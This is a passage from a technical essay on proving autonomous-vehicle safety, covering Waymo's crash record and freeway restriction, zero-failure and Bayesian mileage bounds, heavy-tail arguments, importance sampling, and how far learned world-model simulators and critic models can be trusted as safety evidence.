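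These numbers do not show whether the June update failed. The sources describe 13 entries in April and May and 11 incidents in October and November, but they give no freeway mileage for either period, so the rate may have fallen. The incidents are also not independent. Five happened on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Vehicles in a fleet share their software, so a cone layout that misleads one may well mislead the next. A safety case could still include a claim about how often the vehicles enter closed lanes, but not a claim that the update had stopped them from doing so.

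Removing freeways also sends trips that would have used them onto surface streets, where they take longer and encounter more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. The ODD does not show this effect. Whether passengers and others are safer overall depends on the crash rates on both types of road. The restriction reliably keeps the vehicles away from people working on a freeway, while still allowing Waymo to drive on California's surface streets. The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo demonstrates that its corrective actions are effective, which will require evidence that the vehicles recognise closed lanes and stay out of them.

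## What miles driven on the road can prove

Miles driven in service directly sample the operating distribution, meaning the situations a vehicle meets on the road at their real frequencies. Nobody has to list those situations in advance or guess how common each one is. But a safe vehicle has very few of the events the safety case is about, so the evidence accumulates slowly.

### The zero-failure bound

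Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability *p* of a failure in every mile, and a failure in one mile does not affect any other. The probability of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to *e*^(−*pn*). The largest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies *e*^(−*pn*) = 0.05, which gives *pn* = 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. With 95% confidence, therefore,

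*p* < 3 / *n*

If a vehicle drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is at most three per million miles, with 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6 per million miles. The 95% confidence level means that a vehicle with a rate above three per million would have had at most a 5% chance of driving those miles without a failure. The probability that the rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what was known about the vehicle beforehand.

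In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred test vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher.

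These distances assume a perfect record. After one death, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the fleet needs 435 million miles to support the same claim. To estimate a fatality rate of this size to within 20%, rather than just bound it, a team would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive far enough to demonstrate safety before release. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so driving 275 million miles is no longer impossible. But Waymo drove most of its miles with the public already on board, and a safety case has to justify the first driverless trip.

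### The older argument about very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had already described the same difficulty in aviation, where critical equipment must have fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures an hour. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. With their mathematical description of ignorance, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

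*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If a system has run for some period without a failure, the chance that it will run equally long again without one is only one half. For an even chance of 10^9 hours without a failure, an observer would first have to see 10^9 failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

They then asked whether other evidence could fill the gap. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, an observer who knows nothing else should put the probability that it succeeds next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 86% after five successes. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity for software. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Combining all this evidence supports a stronger claim than testing alone, but in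 some applications the claim would still fall short of the required reliability by several orders of magnitude.

Readers credited the paper with fixed limits, such as a failure probability of 10^−4 per demand. Littlewood and Strigini replied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they had set no such limits, and that feasibility depends on the system, the claim and the confidence required. For driving, the American fatality rate is about 2.7 × 10^−7 an hour, assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour. That is some 270 times the aviation target, so a large fleet can collect meaningful evidence about a target at that level, even though the aviation target would be out of reach.

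### Using evidence from before the road test

Engineers know something about a vehicle before it drives on public roads. With Bayesian inference, they can express that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. But when the tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and engineers can rarely justify a complete distribution.

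Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for only a partial prior, consisting of a target *ε* for the failure rate and the confidence *θ*, before road testing, that the vehicle meets it. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the least confidence in the final claim.

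Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most *p*, which is less ambitious than the target *ε*, and the vehicle has driven *n* miles without a failure. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly *ε*, with probability *θ*, or just above *p*, with probability 1 − *θ*. These two rates are as close together as the assessor's statement allows, so a clean record does the least to distinguish them. Bayes' theorem then gives

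confidence = *θe*^(−*εn*) / [*θe*^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)*e*^(−*pn*)]

Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*p* − *ε*)

Suppose a vehicle must be at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 × 10^−8 deaths per mile, and the target rate is a hundred times lower. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets the target, it must drive 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. With 10% prior confidence, it must drive 476 million. The two methods require the same distance when prior confidence is about 49%.

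At 95% prior confidence, the formula requires no miles, because the assessor already believes the claim. Prior evidence can therefore replace road miles only to the extent that someone can defend it. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this evidence partly on simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and can stop the vehicle, since engineers can verify these by conventional methods. For an end-to-end policy without such a subsystem, it is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers.

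The advantage also disappears if people die. After 43 deaths, the conservative method needs 78.9 billion miles to show a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers, even with 90% prior confidence, while the classical approach needs 5 billion. That many deaths would be very unlikely if the vehicle were a hundred times safer, as the assessor had expected.

In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, a 2021 presentation, Strigini, one of the method's developers, accepts that the strong priors needed for lifetime claims are "not commonly believable as of now". He proposes a more modest claim about how likely the next stretch of driving is to pass without a death. With 90% prior confidence in a very low death rate, the probability is about 94% for a stretch five times as long as the clean record so far. One vehicle-year without a death would then support five more, and those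 six would support another thirty. This matches how robotaxi fleets have grown, but the calculation assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same, and retraining changes the vehicle.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the strongest public record. Its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the Waymo Safety Impact page. The page compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The human benchmark uses police reports and estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles, and excludes freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark by where its own vehicles drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Data on Waymo's crashes come from the reports that federal rules require, and the comparison includes crashes regardless of fault.

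| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 0.34 | 0.03 | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
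| Injury crash with a cyclist | 0.24 | 0.03 | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 0.16 | 0.03 | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals as error bars on graphs. The intervals in the table are approximations calculated from crash counts, some of which were worked out from the published differences. The calculation takes the human benchmark as exact, which makes the intervals too narrow, but only slightly, because the human data cover billions of miles and nearly all the sampling uncertainty comes from Waymo's side. The differences are too large for chance alone to explain.

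The figure for serious crashes has improved with each update, from 92% at 170 million miles to 94% at 220 million miles, at the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), and 95% in June. All three percentages are consistent with the same three crashes, so the figure probably improved because Waymo's cars drove more miles without a fourth. A fourth crash would have lowered the June figure to 93%. The count may still rise, because Waymo does not classify a crash as serious until it has obtained the police report.

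The size of the reduction depends on the human benchmark as well as the vehicle. In San Francisco, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human rate of 6.71, a reduction of 90%. In Los Angeles, Waymo's rate was slightly higher, at 0.86, but the human rate was 2.49, so the reduction was 65%. A safety case for a new city therefore cannot simply use the overall percentage.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, almost half of its total injury crashes, while the benchmark predicts 169. The published totals do not separate crashes in which the Waymo vehicle was hit from those in which it hit someone else.

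Other methods support the overall result. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless vehicles and human drivers, without using mileage. It reports that its results agree in direction with Waymo's reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, but this method cannot establish that driverless vehicles have fewer total crashes per mile.

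### Objections and replies

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Koopman objects to comparing new robotaxis with all human drivers, a group that includes drunk and very young drivers and many people in old cars without modern safety features. Waymo replies that the comparison measures its effect on today's traffic. In the insurance study, the reductions were still 86% and 90% against drivers of recent cars, which partly answers the objection. Waymo would like to compare its vehicles with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

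Professional drivers would be another suitable comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless vehicles with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there at the time. Human drivers average fewer than one serious crash over that distance, even in San Francisco, so the study could not determine whether driverless vehicles cause less severe harm.

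Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police, although this national figure may not fit every city. Without this correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The adjustment omits time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. These choices change the size of Waymo's advantage, but a better benchmark is unlikely to reverse it, because human drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than the current benchmark to match Waymo.

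The comparison counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo vehicle, because police data do not list vehicles that were not hit. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other, that crash is missing from Waymo's total. The human benchmark also omits such crashes, but Waymo vehicles and human drivers may not cause them equally often, which limits what the comparison can support.

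Koopman criticizes the industry for declaring success before it has statistical confidence about fatality rates. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough miles for a separate fatality comparison and includes deaths in the category of serious injury or worse. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard, and a single death would raise the upper bound to 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human average. Serious injuries are much better evidence at this mileage, but they predict deaths only if the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is similar for robotaxis and human drivers.

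Waymo also cites a reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This evidence depends on how realistic the simulation is.

The record also combines many software releases. Koopman notes that any update, new vehicle or larger operating area can make past results less predictive. Waymo replies that recent releases account for most of the miles, that splitting the data by release would reduce its statistical power, and that researchers have long pooled products from several manufacturers to evaluate features such as automatic emergency braking. These are good reasons to pool the data when estimating the service's past effect, but a safety case makes a claim about one release.

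Suppose a release drives for four weeks, or about 16 million miles, without a serious crash. The zero-failure bound on its serious-crash rate is then 0.19 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. Four weeks would be plenty for crashes that cause any injury, since human drivers would have about 60 of them in that distance and Waymo about 11. An operator can therefore detect a large increase in common crashes within weeks, but its evidence about severe ones still comes mostly from older releases.

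Waymo uses its safety case to decide, before each release, whether its vehicles are safe enough, and does not present the comparison as proof of that. It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether its process worked. The record measures the whole service, including the remote staff who advise vehicles in unusual situations, so a safety case that relies on these miles has to include the same support in its stated context.

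### A good average and one bad situation

A fleet can have a low average failure rate and still handle a particular situation badly. Suppose it encounters a police officer directing traffic from behind a parked truck once every million miles, or about 270 times in 270 million miles. Even if none of these encounters ends in a failure, the zero-failure bound allows a failure rate of 3/270, or about 1.1% per encounter. The bound is weaker for rarer situations.

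| The situation occurs once in | Encounters in 270 million miles | Failure rate per encounter that a clean record still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 2,700 | 0.11% |
| 1 million miles | 270 | 1.1% |
| 10 million miles | 27 | 10.5% |
| 90 million miles | 3 | 63% |

For small numbers of encounters *m*, the table uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*), because 3/*m* is then too high.

A failure rate of 1.1% in the police officer example would add 0.011 failures per million miles. Even if every failure caused a serious injury, the added rate would be about a twentieth of the human rate for serious crashes. A vehicle could therefore fail in one of every 90 such encounters and still look far safer on average than human drivers.

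The closed-lane incidents of 2026 led to no reported collisions, so they did not affect Waymo's comparison with human drivers. Koopman calls this kind of pattern a risk hot spot. In an extreme thought experiment, automated vehicles reduce annual road deaths in the United States from 40,000 to 10,000, but all the victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding vehicles that ran red lights. Few people would accept this result, even though average safety has improved greatly.

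Koopman would treat a better average as one requirement among others, such as obeying traffic law and not shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. A safety case can address such requirements with separate claims about school crossings, emergency scenes or roadworks. Each claim needs its own count of encounters and failures, including failures that caused no harm, and 270 million miles may provide very few of either.

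The company must also record the encounters in enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows the planned path or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily. The paper's invented log covers 50,000 decisions by one software version at city junctions with traffic lights, in dry daylight and within a narrow range of speeds. It contains two failures of each type.

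If the log recorded only that there were four failures, anywhere from none to all of them could be missed dangers. The 95% upper bound on missed dangers would be 0.006% of decisions if none were and 0.018% if all four were. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious use of such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. It is also hard to decide whether an intervention was necessary, because braking changes what happens next and analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

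### Situations that have not occurred yet

Separate claims are possible only for situations that somebody has identified. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses past observations to estimate how much is still missing. If a log contains *N* events, and *N*₁ types of event appear in it exactly once, then

probability that the next event is of a new type ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

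Suppose the operator of the hospital shuttle has logged 200 unusual events and sorted them into 60 types. Thirty of these types have occurred only once, including a runaway wheelchair and a fallen awning. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new type is about 30/200, or 15%. This is because an event picked at random from the log has a 15% chance of being the only one of its type, in which case it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199.

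The estimate requires no guess about how many types of event exist, but it depends on how the operator sorts the events. If a runaway wheelchair and a runaway pram count as one type, fewer types will have been seen only once. The estimate also assumes that the route and traffic stay the same. It does not measure how dangerous the new events will be or whether the policy will handle them.

Koopman (2018) used two invented cases to explain why this matters for road testing. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise on average once every million miles, and its developers drive a billion miles. The counts in the table follow from Koopman's assumptions.

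| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen at least once | 100 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost none | about 990 |
| Good-Turing chance that the next surprise is new | Almost 0% | 99% |
| Miles between surprises once every kind seen is fixed | Extremely many | 1.01 million |

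The failure rate during testing is the same in both cases. In the first, the developers can fix nearly everything. In the second, they have seen only 1% of the kinds of surprise, so the vehicle is hardly any safer after about a thousand successful repairs. A distribution has a heavy tail when it has so many rare events that together they matter. According to Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach safety just by driving and fixing failures as they appear.

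Older software gives some support for this view. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. They also describe a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Each further gain in reliability needed proportionally more testing because the frequent faults had appeared first.

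Public data do not show how heavy the tail is for driving. Waymo's crash comparison uses 11 crash types, which are far too broad for a useful Good-Turing estimate. A company could make such an estimate from its internal logs. In a safety case, the number of types of situation seen only once would be more informative than a statement that the fleet has met many unusual situations.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that a surprising situation may be made up entirely of familiar parts. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks similar to a construction worker holding one. The vehicle may drive on after stopping at the fixed sign, but it has to wait for the worker to turn the handheld one. Koopman doubts that developers can collect enough of these combinations and expects robotaxis to need remote assistants for a long time. Remote assistance depends on the vehicle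 recognising that it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

The heavy-tail argument is mainly about how hard further improvement will be, and it does not show that current harm is high. Crash records include harm from every situation the fleet has met, whether or not anyone has named it. With three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper end of the 95% interval is 0.03 per million miles, well below the human rate. This bound covers the combined harm from rare situations, provided future driving resembles past driving and the crashes are independent.

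Some rare events affect many vehicles together, which breaks the assumption of independence. Koopman's example is a power outage, when many robotaxis may need remote help at once. An earthquake would have a similar effect. If a city has one such event in ten years, a thousand vehicles operating there for two years are no more likely to experience it than a single vehicle would be. The thousand vehicles collect far more miles, but evidence about these events depends on how many years and cities the record covers.

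## What simulation can prove when the simulator is also learned

A simulator can produce a rare situation ten thousand times in an afternoon without putting anyone at risk. Engineers can also run the same tests on every new release before it drives on public roads. Waymo says it has simulated tens of billions of miles of driving, while its vehicles drive a few million miles on real roads each week. Simulated miles are evidence about driving on real roads only if the simulated world responds to the vehicle roughly as the real one would. In the newest simulators, a neural network generates that response.

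### From a scenario to a failure rate

A scenario test starts with a type of situation and its parameters. For the hospital shuttle, the situation might be a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. The parameters would include how far ahead the pedestrian appears, how fast they walk and how wet the road is. The team picks values and runs the policy in closed loop. Several times a second, the simulator moves the shuttle and the pedestrian and produces new sensor data. A scoring program then records whether they collided, how close they came and how hard the shuttle braked.

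The team still has to weight the results by how often each case occurs on the road. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Distance at which the pedestrian appears | Share of real encounters | Collisions in 1,000 simulated runs | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 m | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| 20 to 30 m | 9% | 2 | 0.018% |
| Under 20 m | 1% | 150 | 0.150% |

The shuttle hit the pedestrian in 5.1% of the simulated runs, but the overall collision rate is 0.168% per encounter when each case is weighted by its estimated share of encounters. If the closest cases make up 3% of encounters and the most distant ones 88%, the rate is 0.468%. Even a perfect simulator can't supply these shares, so the team has to estimate them from road data.

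### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator can take hours per model, so researchers often score policies on recordings instead. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues tested how well such scores predict driving performance. They trained 45 models to steer through CARLA's virtual towns, measured each model's steering error on recorded drives and then let it drive. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in size, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.77 when the recordings included views from cameras turned 30 degrees to each side, which resemble what a car sees after drifting off course.

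Two of the models had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. A large but brief error can cause a crash while hardly changing the average.

Open-loop scores also penalise valid alternatives and leave out the reactions of other road users, as Guan and colleagues point out. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) note that a merge to the left and a merge to the right can have the same error relative to the recorded path, even if another car occupies one of the lanes. They repeated the 2018 comparison with 82 variants of a newer model, on longer routes with more complex traffic. Two error measures that had done well in 2018 now had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties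 for infractions. Giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69.

Newer open-loop benchmarks check a planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress. Wang, Jiang and colleagues' *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) collected published results from one such benchmark, NAVSIM, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 across eight systems. When the open-loop ranking used the older measure, distance from the human driver's path, the correlation was −0.36 across seven systems, which could easily be due to chance.

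The figure of 0.90 offers limited support for a safety case because Bench2Drive's driving score also rewards progress. Progress along the route was the part of the NAVSIM score that best predicted that score, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding at-fault collisions. SafeDrive had the best collision score in NAVSIM but came fifth of eight in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. NAVSIM therefore seems useful for finding systems that drive well overall, but these results are weak evidence that it can identify the ones that collide least.

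Results from other comparisons are mixed. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the largest open-loop error also drove worst, but the model with the smallest error did not drive best. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) compared a policy trained only on recordings with two trained in simulators. The first was more accurate on recorded drives but failed the closed-loop tests. About 500 users drove with the other two in openpilot, a driver-assistance system, for about two months. Developers can reasonably use open-loop scores to discard weak candidates, but a claim about collisions needs closed-loop tests.

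### Making dangerous events more common

Closed-loop tests in ordinary traffic have the same drawback as road miles, since nearly all of them are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour more common in the tests and then corrects for it. If *x* is a course of events, *P*(*x*) its probability in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, then

crash rate = average over all tests of [crash(*x*) × *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]

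where crash(*x*) is 1 if the vehicle crashes and 0 if it does not. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the test raises this to one trip in two. Each crash after such a cut-in then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 of a crash.

Choosing *q* is hard when many vehicles interact. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose it. The surrounding cars normally behave like human drivers in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move with a learned probability. To reduce noise in training, Feng and colleagues removed the harmless moments and joined up the critical ones. In one experiment this eliminated 99.3% of the time steps.

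Each test in their basic experiment was 400 m of driving on a simulated two-lane highway. The vehicle crashed in about one test in 6.3 million in ordinary traffic and about one in 310 in the accelerated version. Each accelerated crash therefore counted, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary tests but only about 91,000 accelerated ones, a reduction by a factor of 2,100. The factor was 2,370 at a simulated German roundabout and ranged from about a thousand to a hundred thousand over all experiments. The team also used the method on two test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual vehicles.

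The correction works only if *P* describes real traffic. Feng and colleagues built their simulated traffic from recordings of human driving and treat results in it as representative of the road. If drivers in a new city cut in three times as often as those in the recordings, each crash after a cut-in gets only a third of the weight it should. More tests would then narrow the confidence interval around a wrong figure. A manoeuvre that has zero probability in the traffic model contributes nothing to the estimate, however often people do it. Importance sampling therefore lets developers measure known rare events with far fewer tests, but it doesn't reveal rare events missing from the traffic model.

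### Simulators and critics that learn from data

CARLA's developers built its towns and vehicles by hand, and its images differ visibly from real camera images. Developers can instead reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions, so that the vehicle can take a slightly different path from the recorded one. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran the same driving system three times each on a real route, in a plain simulator and in a reconstruction. The paths in the reconstruction were closer to the real ones than those in the plain simulator. However, reconstructions become unreliable where the cameras recorded too little. According to *Argus* (2026), those in the AlpaSim simulator are faithful only near the recorded path, so AlpaSim keeps the vehicle within 4 m of it.

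A world model is a network trained to predict how a scene will develop, given what has happened so far and what the vehicle does, and it can generate scenes that nobody recorded. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced one that is adapted from Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates both camera and laser data. Engineers can change the weather or the time of day with a text prompt, move other road users, or send the vehicle along a different route. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac.

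*GAIA-2* (2025) describes a world model, built by the British company Wayve, that generates views from several cameras. According to EVMagz, the model's successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters and was trained on about ten times as much data as GAIA-2. Wayve uses GAIA-3 to generate dangerous variations of a scene and to repeat the same test for vehicles with different camera positions.

Waymo has also automated much of the scoring. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a single foundation model, which the company adapts into three large models: a driver, a simulator and a critic. Smaller models learn from these and do the everyday work. The critic searches driving logs for poor behaviour, and Waymo generates better responses as new training data. Waymo then tests the retrained driver in the simulator, where the critic checks whether the problem is fixed. In its August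 2026 account, Waymo warns that without a discerning critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". A critic adapted from the same model as the driver gives less protection against that risk than one developed separately.

### When the driver and the critic miss the same thing

The probability that a failure goes unnoticed is

P(driver fails) × P(critic misses the failure, given that the driver failed)

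Suppose the driver mishandles 1% of a class of cases, such as lanes closed with an unusual arrangement of cones. If the critic's errors are independent of the driver's and it misses 10% of these failures, 0.1% of cases in the class are unnoticed failures. If it misses 80% because it tends to err on the same cases as the driver, the figure rises to 0.8%. The table shows the result for 100,000 cases, assuming that the critic raises no false alarms.

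| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the driver mishandles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures the critic flags | 900 | 200 |
| Failures that go unnoticed | 100 | 800 |
| Failure rate the team observes | 0.9% | 0.2% |

With the shared blind spot, the team misses more failures, so the same driver appears to fail less than a quarter as often. Testing the critic on known failures might not reveal the problem, because a person or model has already noticed all of them. People could instead review a random sample of the cases the critic passed. In 1,000 of these cases, they should find about one failure if the errors are independent and about eight if the blind spot is shared, provided they recognise the failures themselves.

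A blind spot in the simulator is harder to find this way. If a world model always generates cones in neat rows, the driver is never tested on a harder arrangement, so there is no failure for the critic or a person to notice. GAIA-2 can also generate scenes from the internal values of Wayve's driving model. This gives engineers flexible control, but if the driving model represents a wheelchair and a pram in the same way, scenes generated from its values may show no difference between them either.

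Waymo gives no figure for how often its driver and critic make the same mistake. Their mistakes probably don't overlap completely, even though both come from one model. A critic that examines a finished drive can use what happened after each decision, which the driver could not. If the simulator stores the position of every object, a simple geometric rule can also detect collisions without any learned judgement. Shared blind spots are more dangerous for errors that cause no collision in the test, such as entering a closed freeway lane.

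### Measured gaps between simulation and reality

Realistic images are poor evidence that a world model responds correctly to the vehicle. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, tested two openly available world models, Vista and Epona. They commanded manoeuvres such as a left curve and used another network to identify which manoeuvre the generated video showed.

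| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Visual difference from real driving videos (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos that show the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested period with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos look slightly more realistic, but Epona follows commands much better. Choosing one of the eight manoeuvres at random would match the command 12.5% of the time, so both models respond to commands to some extent. The hospital shuttle needs about 2.7 seconds to stop from 40 km/h, so Vista's error would exceed the limit before the shuttle had stopped. Both models were also poor at following commands to start or stop, and a pedestrian test depends on the vehicle stopping correctly.

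A world model is likely to be least reliable as a simulator when the policy being tested behaves unusually badly. It learns mostly from recordings of competent drivers, who almost never keep driving towards a pedestrian. If a faulty policy does so, the model has few examples from which to predict what happens next.

Companies' own simulators may be much better than these two research models. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of a driving policy in a learned simulator and in real vehicles. The absolute correlations between simulated and real results were 0.88 for hazardous lane changes and 0.84 for late braking, and the rankings matched. But with only six versions, the approximate 95% intervals run from 0.24 to 0.99 and from 0.09 to 0.98. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve's early studies found that tests in GAIA-3 closely mirror real driving, but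 it gives no figures for the match.

A simulator can also rank policies perfectly and still get their failure rates wrong, for example by halving all of them. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real results for robots that handle objects, but the scores were slightly higher in simulation. This bias matters little to a developer choosing between two policies, but it matters more in a safety case, which has to compare a failure rate with a fixed threshold.

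### Physical scene descriptions, road data and the UN rules

Engineers can depend less on learned judgement if the simulated scene is described explicitly. Waymo's foundation model produces compact descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road, as well as internal values that people cannot read. The simulator can generate sensor data from these descriptions, and Waymo calls this approach physically correct. Engineers can then check speeds and distances with ordinary rules. They still need other evidence that a generated pedestrian at dusk appears in the policy's sensor data as a real one would, and that a real pedestrian would have moved the same way.

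Training on outside data should also help. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so Waymo can simulate situations that its own fleet has never recorded. But the driver also draws on an outside model, Gemini, and the two may share some gaps.

Comparing simulated drives with real ones can correct some of the simulator's errors. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, start with a set of road drives and replay each of them in simulation. They then simulate many more drives and calculate

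estimated real average = road average + *b* × (average of the additional simulated drives − average of the replays)

where *b* depends on how closely the simulated and real results are related. Suppose the shuttle brakes hard 3.0 times per 100 km on the road, 2.5 times in replays of the same drives and 2.7 times in the additional simulated drives. The road sample was apparently a little easier than usual, so with *b* = 1 the estimate rises to 3.2. The simulator underestimates hard braking, but a constant error of this kind cancels out because it affects both simulated averages equally.

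The number of road drives saved depends on the correlation *ρ* between simulated and real results. With unlimited simulated drives, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − *ρ*² times its original value. For the same precision, the team needs 19% as many road drives if *ρ* is 0.9, and 75% as many if *ρ* is 0.5. The method also assumes that the road drives and the simulated ones sample the same mix of conditions. Luo and colleagues apply it to averages and treat rare failures as a separate problem. A few thousand road drives may contain no serious crashes, in which case the team can't use them to calibrate the simulator's crash rate.

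The UN rules of June 2026 require test environments, including virtual tools, to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). A UNECE proposal from the same month would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. The draft guidance on the rules also covers the credibility of simulation.

Oefinger and colleagues argue that established ways of assessing a simulator do not fit generative world models, because these methods assume that engineers built the simulator from known physics. They propose that developers specify the conditions and length of time for which a learned simulator's responses are valid, and that the simulator block tests outside these limits. Developers would also have to separate the simulator's errors from the policy's and, before using simulated results as safety evidence, measure how well they predict real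 results within the limits. But general methods for setting such limits and detecting when a test exceeds them do not yet exist, and Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* finds no existing benchmark adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

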